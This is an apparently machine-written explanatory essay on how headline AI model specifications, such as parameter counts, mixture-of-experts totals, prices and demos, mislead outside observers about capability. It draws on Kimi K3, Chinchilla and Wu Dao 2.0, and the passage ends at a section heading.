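# How Headline Model Specifications Mislead Outside Observers About Frontier AI Capability

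## What a model announcement tells an outsider

A company releasing a new AI language model usually announces it on a web page, often with a technical report or a "model card" (a summary of the model's design and test results). Most people who hear about the model learn only its headline specifications, a few prominent details such as its size, its score on a well-known test, its training cost, or what it built in a demonstration. Analysts, government officials, journalists and independent evaluators use these to estimate the model's capability and its distance from the frontier (the most capable models at the time). The figures are often accurate, but the estimates go wrong because most headline specifications describe something other than what the model can do.

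### One launch, taken apart

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), begins with the model's 2.8 trillion parameters and context window of one million tokens. Two days later, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) gave the parameter count in its second sentence.

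The parameter count measures a model's size. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and K3 has 2.8 trillion of them.

The context window is also a measure of size, the maximum number of tokens (each roughly a short word or part of a word) that a model can take in at once. It does not show how well the model works near that limit. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Moonshot AI measured 90.4 when K3 had the full million tokens available, and 91.2 when the surrounding software condensed its history at 300,000 tokens. Allowing more than 300,000 tokens therefore brought no gain on that test.

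A leaderboard rank is a test result that depends on the other models listed as well as on the model itself. DeepLearning.AI's article *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* put K3 third on the Intelligence Index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, with 57 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest public models. CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, written after Moonshot published the model's parameters, gives nearly the same score, 57.1, but puts K3 fourth.

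The price is a commercial decision. Moonshot charged $3.00 per million input tokens, $0.30 if its servers had already processed and stored them, and $15.00 per million output tokens. On launch day, Axios reported "roughly $12 per million tokens" in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), which matches none of these prices. Any single figure must be a blend of them, and the blend depends on the work. For coding jobs, Moonshot reported that over 90% of input was already stored, which would make the average input price about 57 cents per million tokens or less.

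Moonshot's post showcases a small processor that K3 laid out and verified in simulation during one autonomous 48-hour run. An outsider can conclude that K3 did this once, but the post does not give the number of attempts or of other projects that Moonshot tried and left out.

The launch post has almost no information about what went into training K3. It doesn't give the training cost or the number of training tokens, only Moonshot's estimate that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as that of its predecessor, Kimi K2.

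### Capability, and the conditions attached to it

A model's capability is what it can do on a stated range of tasks, under stated conditions, at a stated rate of success. For example, Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports that K3 answers 43.5% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, without tools and 56.0% with them. The statement "K3 is a 2.8-trillion-parameter model" describes the model's size, not its capability.

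Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Whether the model can use tools is one of the test settings, which are everything the tester fixes: the prompt, any worked examples, the number of samples, the tools, the token budget and the scaffold. A scaffold (also called a "harness") is the software around the model that lets it use tools and work through many steps.

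Settings can change a ranking. In the same model card, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.6 Sol on Humanity's Last Exam by 49.8 to 44.5 without tools, but with tools the two are nearly tied, at 57.9 and 58.0. Sometimes settings hardly matter. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's own scaffold and 67.3 in a different one. An outsider cannot know in advance which case applies, so a score reported without its settings is incomplete.

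Four things often stand in for capability in news and policy papers, and it helps to keep each apart from it.

- **Size.** *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model that uses 23 billion parameters on each token, fewer than all but one of the models in its comparison. It came first or second among open models on most tests of coding and of multi-step work with tools. It fell well behind on research-level physics problems, which is a reason to state the range of tasks.
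- **Cost.** At their highest effort settings, K3 worked through the Intelligence Index for $0.95 per task and Claude Fable 5 for $2.75, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Their scores were three points apart.
- **Popularity.** In blind comparisons run by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred K3's web-page code to that of every leading American model. Moonshot's own list of limitations nonetheless concedes "a noticeable gap in user experience" behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both can be true, since voters judged finished front-end pages and not a week of working with the model.
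- **Usefulness.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts wrote, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that results before release do not reliably predict practical value or risk. Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real tasks hard.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) had models play the board game Risk against the clock. GPT-5.1 did best among OpenAI's models, ahead of newer ones, probably because timed turns reward speed as well as good reasoning. This is one game in one scaffold, which is too little evidence to rank models. But it suggests that a newer model may not do better when conditions differ from those of the launch table.

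### The chain from inputs to performance

A developer starts with data, computing power, and a design with a certain number of parameters. Pretraining turns these into a base model. The network predicts the next token over an enormous quantity of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Post-training is all later training. It usually includes worked examples of the behavior the developer wants, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), for example, describes generating examples of tool use on a large scale, then applying reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. After post-training, a tester puts the model into a scaffold, fixes the other settings and obtains a score.

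Outsiders can often estimate one of the inputs for themselves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training, and for pretraining it is approximately

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses on each token and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. To process one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so four more. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is the standard example. It is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, its training compute was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula leaves out post-training, abandoned runs and some of the arithmetic on long texts,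 so it gives the scale of the main run and not a full account of the project.

Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It has 1 trillion parameters in total, of which 32 billion are active on any one token, and it was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Putting the active parameter count and the token count into the formula gives about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Compared with GPT-3, K2 is almost six times as large by total parameters and less than a fifth as large by active parameters, and it took over nine times the compute to train. An observer's impression of K2 could therefore depend heavily on which of these comparisons they see.

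The table shows where the headline specifications sit on the chain.

| Stage | Headline specification found there | What can still come between it and capability |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Parameter count, training compute, training cost | Quality of data, training methods, post-training, test settings |
| Base model | Usually none; pretraining loss (how badly the model predicts unseen text) would belong here | Post-training, test settings |
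| Post-trained model | Context window | How well the model uses the window, test settings |
| Measured performance | Benchmark score, leaderboard place | Tasks and conditions unlike those of the test |
| Chosen example | Demonstration | The rate of success, which one example cannot give |

The price of using the model is not part of the chain that leads to capability. For the other figures, the further up the chain a figure is, the more can change between it and the capability.

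Kimi K2's successors are good evidence that a model can improve without any change in its parameter count, so an outsider tracking that number would miss the progress. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, every K2 release from early 2026 onward kept the same 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, but K2.5 and then K2.6 each took the lead among open models on the Intelligence Index. The programmer Simon Willison recorded on his weblog (Willison (2026)) that the coding-software firm Cursor built its Composer 2 model on K2.5 by continuing the pretraining and adding a great deal of reinforcement learning.

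The pattern extends beyond one model family. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from size alone. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in the initial training. Parameter counts were therefore a better guide to capability in GPT-3's generation than they are now, which may be part of why people still quote them.

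Inputs still matter. K3 is nearly three times the size of K2 and much stronger. But Moonshot also changed the architecture, the data and the training recipe, and outsiders can't tell from the announcement how much of the improvement came from each change.

### Who is outside, and what they cannot see

An outside observer is anyone who must judge a model without the developer's records, including reporters on launch day and people with official duties. Agarwal and Jain are a deputy director general at India's national identity authority and an intern there. Their paper, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), compares Indian models with the world's best using only published scores.

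One thing outsiders lack is access. If a developer doesn't release a model's weights, the file containing its parameters, outsiders can use the model only through the developer's own service. K3's weights were due eleven days after the launch, so the first judgments, as Axios noted, came before anyone outside the company could inspect the model or run it independently. Unreleased models are even harder to account for. Moonshot says that late in K3's development, an early version was already doing most of the team's work on optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Outsiders could not have included that version in their comparisons at the time.

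A model announcement can omit figures that outsiders need to estimate training compute. Moonshot withheld K3's active parameter count at launch, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gave an outside estimate of 50 billion. The later model card gives the true figure, 104 billion. An analyst who used the estimate in C ≈ 6ND would have calculated less than half the actual training compute, regardless of the number of training tokens.

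That error made K3 look smaller than it was. Other errors make models look more capable than they are, and a reader of Agarwal and Jain's survey could make both kinds. The Indian company Sarvam AI reports that its largest model scores 90.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 98.6 on the mathematics test MATH-500. Those tests no longer separate strong models, and frontier developers have stopped reporting them, so a reader who saw only these scores would wrongly place the model near the frontier. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, it scores 11.2, against 64.7 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Ten of the twelve organizations that the Indian government supports had no published scores in the areas surveyed, which a reader could easily take for inability. Agarwal and Jain do not draw that conclusion, because a missing score may mean that nobody ran the test, that the developer ran it and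 kept the result private, or that the test did not apply, and outsiders cannot tell which from the public record.

Interests also push claims about capability in both directions. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an analyst's newsletter article, observes that developers gain from exaggerating what their models can do, while many of the people who shape the discussion of AI gain from playing down the best open models. It recommends evaluators who are independent of the companies with the most at stake. That seems right, but it does little to help an official who needs an answer in launch week.

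### The order in which to check an announcement

A reader with limited time should start with performance and work back toward the inputs, roughly the reverse of the order in K3's launch post.

1. Establish exactly which model is on offer, at what effort setting, and whether outsiders can use it yet. K3 launched with maximum effort as its only mode, so every early score describes that mode.
2. Look for results from a tester other than the developer, on tasks close to the ones that matter. If there are none, the capability is unknown for now, and a blank in a table should go down as a blank.
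3. Read the notes under the benchmark table. They show who ran each score and whether the rival models had the same tools, scaffold and budget.
4. Compare prices by the cost of a finished task.
5. Turn to the inputs. Find the active parameter count and the number of training tokens, compute C, and use it as a check on plausibility. A result far out of line with the compute is a reason to look harder at the test, or at the training method, before believing or dismissing it.
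6. Leave the total parameter count and the demonstrations until last. A demonstration is useful mainly as a suggestion of what to test, and the number to ask the developer for is how many attempts it took.

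## Reading a parameter count

Parameter counts became headline numbers because of research that, at the time, seemed to justify the attention. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss of each, meaning how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss fell smoothly as the models grew. Given plenty of training data, it followed

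L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which is about 0.95, so each doubling in size cuts the loss by about 5%.

Loss also fell with more training text. Because C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles a model's size can train it on only half as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. By that calculation, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on less than twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote, though they left open whether lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks.

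OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared a few months later with 175 billion parameters. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. All three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens of text, so the largest model also used the most compute, which made a ranking by size look more informative than it was. Yet Megatron-Turing NLG, with nearly twice as many parameters as Gopher, beat it by less than one point on average across four common-sense tests with scores for both models.

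### Gopher and Chinchilla

Those scores come from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, their DeepMind paper, showed that developers had been dividing their compute badly between model size and training data. The team trained over 400 models and estimated the best division in three ways. In one, they set nine fixed compute budgets and trained models of different sizes within each, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that the total compute stayed the same. Final loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had seen too little text. As the compute budget C grew, the best size and the best number of tokens both grew roughly as C^0.5, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens.

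The disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came largely from how they scheduled training. Training adjusts a model's parameters in large steps at first and smaller steps later, on a schedule the developer chooses in advance. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model and treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. But a model partway through a long schedule has not yet had its final small steps, so it does worse than a model whose schedule ends at that point. Kaplan and colleagues therefore underestimated how well short runs work. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this error contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than training data.

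A formula that they fitted to their own runs shows why size alone stops helping:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here A, B, α and β are positive constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training text. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, so if a developer keeps D at 300 billion, the third stays the same however large the model gets.

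To test the prediction, the team used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on over four times as many tokens.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute by 6ND (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
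| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (facts from memory, 64 worked examples) | 28.2% | 35.5% |

At six operations per parameter per training token, Chinchilla's training compute was about 17% higher than Gopher's, but Hoffmann and colleagues, who counted the operations in more detail, treat the two budgets as equal. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and on 58 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which has over seven times as many parameters, on three of four common-sense tests.

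This was one pair of models, and they differed in more than size and amount of training text. Chinchilla also had a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different mix of data and a modified way of splitting text into tokens. Its larger training text was also more likely to contain test material, which is why the team put less weight on tests of plain text prediction. These differences probably don't explain gaps of seven to eleven points in favor of a model a quarter of the size.

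### How a small model can match a large one

In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. Willison noted that it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind both GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. The size gap is a little misleading, since GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion of its parameters on each token. Willison also found that the Qwen model is prone by default to "wildly overthinking things", so part of its score may come from using more tokens on each answer. Still, a ranking by parameter count would have placed it far below the other two.

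Longer training is one reason that small models can do this. Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, stresses that the ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A larger model also costs more to run for every token it serves, so a company with millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for much longer. According to the model card, *GLM-5*, the Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, and the model has 40 billion active parameters. That is about 700 tokens per active parameter.

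Better data also helps, though its effect is harder to isolate. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that larger datasets would help only if the data was high quality. When the Chinese company Tencent released its 295-billion-parameter Hy3 in July 2026, it said the model "rivals flagship open-source models with 2-5x parameters" and credited more post-training and higher-quality data. Tencent changed both at once, so its claim doesn't show how much the data contributed.

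Distillation transfers some of a large model's ability to a smaller one. The developer trains the small "student" on answers from the large "teacher", so the student doesn't have to find good answers by trial and error. The student's parameter count does not reflect the teacher's size. The teacher's owner doesn't have to cooperate, because, as the analyst Ben Thompson points out in a passage Willison quotes, the developer only needs to query the teacher through its ordinary paid service. Thompson considers distillation nearly impossible to stop.

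Comparing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 isolates the effect of post-training unusually well. The two models have the same base model, and the developer's description, which Unsloth's *GLM 5.3 GGUF* reproduces, attributes every gain to post-training. Anthropic's red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, gave several models 100 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials, while GLM-5.2, which has the same number of parameters, did so in none. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6%.

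A newer approach makes a network deeper without adding parameters. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token passes once through a stack of layers, and each layer has its own parameters. A looped transformer sends the token through some of those layers again, with the same parameters, so that the second pass refines the result of the first. In *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, Maier (2026) traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Two prominent releases used it in November 2026. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle layers three times for every token (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). Three days later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters and runs part of its stack twice.

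Z.ai says that GLM-5.4 matches models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but it released no benchmark scores for the model. The available scores are for a 30-billion-parameter test model and come from Le Fil IA's *Z AI lance GLM-5.4* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote, so they deserve some caution. With about 10% more training compute, looping raised the test model's score from 19.2 to 30.4 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 47.6 to 56.3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gain on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was only 3.4 points. If these figures are right, looping can help a lot with reasoning in one small model, but they don't establish that a 750-billion-parameter model can match one up to four times as large.

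The estimate C ≈ 6ND is also too low for looped models, because it assumes that each active parameter is used once per token, and a layer that runs twice does twice the arithmetic.

### Counts that developers keep to themselves

OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4 in 2023, and the leading American developers now generally keep the sizes of their main models secret. The usual rumored figure for GPT-4 is about 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI has never confirmed it, but outside observers routinely use it in their calculations.

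More recent rumors are less reliable. In August 2026, before GPT-6 came out, the Chinese technology site TMTPost published *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* ("A 10-trillion-parameter model is bound to be locked in a cage"). It reported a rumor that GPT-6 had 10 trillion parameters, and estimated nearly 8 trillion for Claude Mythos 5 and 3 to 5 trillion for GPT-5.6 without explaining where the estimates came from. These figures are not good evidence of the models' sizes. The article at one point credits Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to OpenAI, and it gives Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 model 3.5 trillion parameters, while Willison gives 2.4 trillion. By the middle, it presents the GPT-6 rumor as OpenAI's own claim about its lead.

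Alibaba's M6 reached 10 trillion parameters in 2021 after ten days of training on 512 chips, yet TMTPost, in the same article, judges it weaker than today's small open models. So even if the GPT-6 rumor were true, the parameter count alone would not put the model at the frontier.

### Estimating size from price and speed

To produce a token, a server has to read parameters from memory, do arithmetic with them and pass results between chips. Each of these takes longer for a larger model, so a service's speed and price give clues to the model's size. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, inferred from such clues that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had significantly fewer parameters than GPT-4, although both were newer and more capable.

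Inferring a model's size from its serving speed is difficult because the bottleneck varies. When a server works slowly through many requests together, the main limit is arithmetic, which depends on how many parameters are active per token. When it has to answer fast, memory and communication matter more, and so does the total number of parameters. Assuming the rumored GPT-4 figures are correct, Epoch AI calculated that the model would behave like a dense model of 275 billion parameters in the slow case and about 950 billion in the fast case. Epoch AI therefore thinks serving speed is a better guide to a model's total size than to its active size.

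An outsider also has to guess the hardware, the number of bits per parameter and the company's profit margin. For example, Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at two speeds and charges twice as much for most tokens on the faster version. Someone who didn't know that both versions were the same model could easily estimate two different sizes from the prices.

### Estimating size from rare facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of size estimates based on price and speed at more than a factor of two, and proposes measuring a model's factual knowledge instead. A model has to store an obscure fact, such as the year a small museum opened, because it can't work it out as it could the answer to a mathematics problem. Earlier experiments suggest that models can store roughly two to four bits of knowledge per parameter, so the number of obscure facts a model can recall sets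 a minimum on its size.

Bojie Li, the chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for founding years, or for the research field of a computer scientist and one piece of that person's work. Six reference models of increasing size fix the tiers. A question goes into a tier if that tier's reference model answers it correctly and the next smaller one does not, and the top tier is for questions that defeat all six. In the current version of the paper, Li tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

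A = α log₁₀(N) + β

Here A is the share of questions the model answers correctly, averaged over the tiers. The slope α is 0.159, so a model ten times as large scores about 16 points higher. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among the 93 models (R² = 0.910). To estimate the size of a closed model, Li measures A and solves for N.

Estimating a model's size from its accuracy magnifies errors. Accuracy rises 16 points for each tenfold increase in size, so a five-point error in accuracy doubles or halves the estimate. Li checked the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models, and the 90% range extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction. Some misses were much larger. The method put Nvidia's Nemotron 70B at about 490 billion parameters and Meta's 109-billion-parameter Llama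 4 Scout at about 18 billion.

The line is least reliable for the largest closed models, which probably have a trillion parameters or more, because only a few of the open models are that large. A model that declines to answer also gets the same score as one that lacks the answer. Li's estimate for Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model.

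The first version of Li's paper, in April 2026, drew wide attention for estimating that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two serious faults. First, the scoring took points off for wrong answers, but Li's code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said that it did not. Small models often guess wrong, so this inflated their scores and flattened the line relating accuracy to size, and a flatter line converts the same accuracy into a larger size. Second, 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters.

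| Analysis | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| Sturgeon and Chan's correction | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 to 8.3 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

Sturgeon and Chan take the drop to 1.5 trillion as evidence that the method depends too heavily on choices about scoring, not as the model's true size. Li accepted the criticism, replying that "no single point estimate is honest" and listing reasonable settings that put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. The revised version no longer penalizes wrong answers, leaves out 89 faulty questions and reports ranges. It can help distinguish a model of 100 billion parameters from one of several trillion if the model answers freely, but it can't determine whether GPT-5.5 is larger than Kimi K3.

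### What a count is good for

A parameter count is most directly useful for estimating how much memory a model needs, which determines who can run it. The weights take up the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At two bytes each, GLM-5.2's 753 billion parameters take up 1.51 terabytes, and the 27 billion in Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier Qwen model, take up 55.6 gigabytes. Developers can also store each parameter in fewer bits, which usually reduces quality somewhat. Willison ran a version of the same Qwen model that took up only 16.8 gigabytes, small enough for a good laptop. Kimi K3 has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2, but its published weights take up almost the same space, 1.56 terabytes, because they average about 4.5 bits per parameter. File size is therefore a better guide than parameter count for planning hardware.

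A parameter count is also a partial guide to how many obscure facts a model can recall. Li compared developers' published scores with model size on several standard tests. Size accounted for 90% of the variation on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, though only ten models had scores. On GPQA Diamond it accounted for 52%. Among models of the same size, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about two points a month as newer models came out, while SimpleQA scores hardly changed. Scores on Li's own questions didn't clearly improve over time at a given size either, and that result held up in every check Sturgeon and Chan ran. A small new model may therefore reason as well as a large old one and still know fewer rare facts, which matters most when it can't search the web.

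A model's parameter count limits how much it can store, and training determines how much of that capacity it uses. Chinchilla answered more factual questions correctly from memory than Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters.

Finally, a count can help compare models within one family if the developer trained them the same way. Li cites earlier work on BLOOM, a family of open models, in which size accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on rare facts. Comparisons between generations are much less reliable. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) gives GLM-5 a score of 50 on the Intelligence Index, up from 42 for GLM-4.7. Z.ai had roughly doubled the parameter count since GLM-4.5, but it had also added 5.5 trillion training tokens and changed the architecture, so the gain can't be credited to size alone. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen3.6-27B even beat the previous generation's much larger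 397-billion-parameter model on every major coding benchmark.

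## Reading a mixture-of-experts total

Many of the largest parameter counts in AI announcements, from Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021 to Kimi K3 in 2026, belong to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. An MoE model uses only a small fraction of its parameters, called the active parameters, on each token, so its total is a poor guide to how much computation went into training. Comparing that total with the parameter count of a dense model such as GPT-3 can therefore make the MoE model look far more advanced than it is. Using the active count instead corrects most of this error, though it isn't a full measure of size either.

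### Inside one layer

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention lets each token draw on the tokens around it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold a large share of a dense model's parameters. An MoE model replaces most or all of them with sets of alternative networks, the experts, and each set has a small network called a router that chooses among them. The AI researcher Raschka describes what happens when a token arrives:

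1. The router gives every expert a score for this token.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. Each chosen expert processes the token.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

In symbols, where x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is its weight,

MoE(x) = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x), summed over the k chosen experts.

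Suppose a layer has eight experts and k = 2, and the two highest scores for a token are 2.0 for expert 3 and 1.0 for expert 7. A common way to turn scores into weights is to make each weight proportional to e raised to the score. Since e^2.0 ≈ 7.39 and e^1.0 ≈ 2.72, expert 3 gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73 of the weight and expert 7 gets 0.27. The layer skips the other six experts for this token. The next token in the same sentence may go to a different pair.

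The router and the experts are trained together, and each expert learns only from the tokens that reach it. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others get little useful training but still count toward the total. Developers therefore add a mechanism that spreads the tokens more evenly. Experts rarely specialize in recognizable subjects such as mathematics or grammar, so a model with 384 experts doesn't have 384 areas of expertise.

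Some designs also have one or more shared experts, which process every token alongside the experts the router picks. To see how the two counts differ, suppose each expert in the example has 10 million parameters, there is one additional shared expert of the same size, and attention and the other common parts have 15 million in total.

Total: 15 + 10 + (8 × 10) = 105 million

Active: 15 + 10 + (2 × 10) = 45 million

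If the developer doubles the number of routed experts to 16 and the layer still uses two per token, the total parameter count rises to 185 million and the active count stays at 45 million. The layer looks 76% bigger, but the arithmetic per token has hardly changed.

### Counting a real model

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives enough detail to repeat this count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model has 61 layers, each with one shared expert and 384 routed experts, of which the router picks six for each token. The model represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, and each expert has an inner width of 3,072. Each expert consists of three 7,168 × 3,072 grids of parameters, which total about 66 million parameters.

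All experts: 385 × 66 million × 61 ≈ 1.55 trillion

Experts that one token uses: 7 × 66 million × 61 ≈ 28 billion

DeepSeek reports 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. The experts therefore make up nearly all of the total but only a little over half of the active count. Most of the remaining 21 billion active parameters are in attention and other parts that every token passes through.

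When estimating a model's active parameters, it is easy to forget the parts that every token uses. At launch, Moonshot AI disclosed that Kimi K3 used 16 of its 896 experts. Multiplying the model's 2.8 trillion parameters by 16/896 gives exactly 50 billion, which matches the early outside estimate but is less than half the true active count of 104 billion. The multiplication would be right only if the whole model consisted of routed experts. The published counts imply that about 55 billion of the 104 billion are in parts that every token uses, and the 16 experts chosen in each layer supply the other 49 billion.

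Developers also count active parameters differently. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.7 billion total parameters. Its active count is 3.31 billion under Nvidia's convention, which leaves out the input embedding (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers), and 3.75 billion with the embedding included. The second count is 13% higher for the same model, so a gap of that size between two developers' active counts may reflect only a difference in convention.

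### Wu Dao 2.0

On June 1, 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) presented Wu Dao 2.0 as a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Reporters compared it with GPT-3, then the best-known language model, which had 175 billion. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, cautioned that "numbers don't tell a full story," then reported that Wu Dao was ten times GPT-3's size. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* described "a mammoth AI seemingly capable of doing everything GPT-3 can do, and more." In the South China Morning Post, Feng, in *US-China tech war*, called it the world's most sophisticated language model and wrote that "the more parameters a model contains, the more sophisticated it is."

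BAAI encouraged this reading. Its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, told the launch conference that "the way to artificial general intelligence is big models and big computer."

The ratio of ten was arithmetically correct, but it compared two different kinds of model. GPT-3 is a dense model, and BAAI built Wu Dao with FastMoE, its own software for training MoE models. Without a count of active parameters, nobody outside BAAI could tell whether Wu Dao used more or less computation per token than GPT-3.

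A more basic problem emerged when two political scientists looked for the model itself. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, reviewed 26 large Chinese models for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, and interviewed researchers at leading Chinese labs. They concluded that the coverage had overhyped Wu Dao 2.0, which was a family of separate models. They name these members and give sizes for them:

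| Member of the Wu Dao 2.0 family | What it handles | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Wen Yuan 2.0 | Language | 11 billion (dense version), 198 billion (MoE version) |
| M6, from Alibaba and Tsinghua University | Images and text | 100 billion (MoE) |
| WenLan 2.0 | Images and text | 5.3 billion |
| CogView | Making images from text | 4 billion |

Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly described a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, which made its capabilities hard to assess. The achievements BAAI announced often belonged to individual models in the family. For example, it said that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E had been beaten by CogView, which has less than a four-hundredth of the advertised parameters. Du's article credits that result to a "sub-model", but Engadget's presents all the abilities as those of one system. Ding and Xiao add that even the benchmark comparisons with GPT-3 may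 not be like for like, because the testers may have written their prompts differently.

The 1.75 trillion figure gave no information about how good BAAI's models were, and there was no documented model of that size to test. Some of the models may well have been among the best of their kind.

Ding and Xiao nevertheless rely on parameter counts elsewhere in their report. They argue that top Chinese models were not far behind Western ones, and they first cite the models' "sheer size", reasoning that scaling laws make parameter counts "a rough proxy for performance". They cite direct benchmark comparisons second. Their own figures show how rough the proxy is, even among dense models. Huawei's PanGu-α had 207 billion parameters and Inspur's Yuan 1.0 had 245 billion, so they were similar in size and both larger than GPT-3. But Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens, so it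 used about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, while Yuan 1.0 used slightly more than GPT-3. Ding and Xiao do mention that Chinchilla slowed the race to build larger models by showing the value of more training data.

### M6-10T and BaGuaLu

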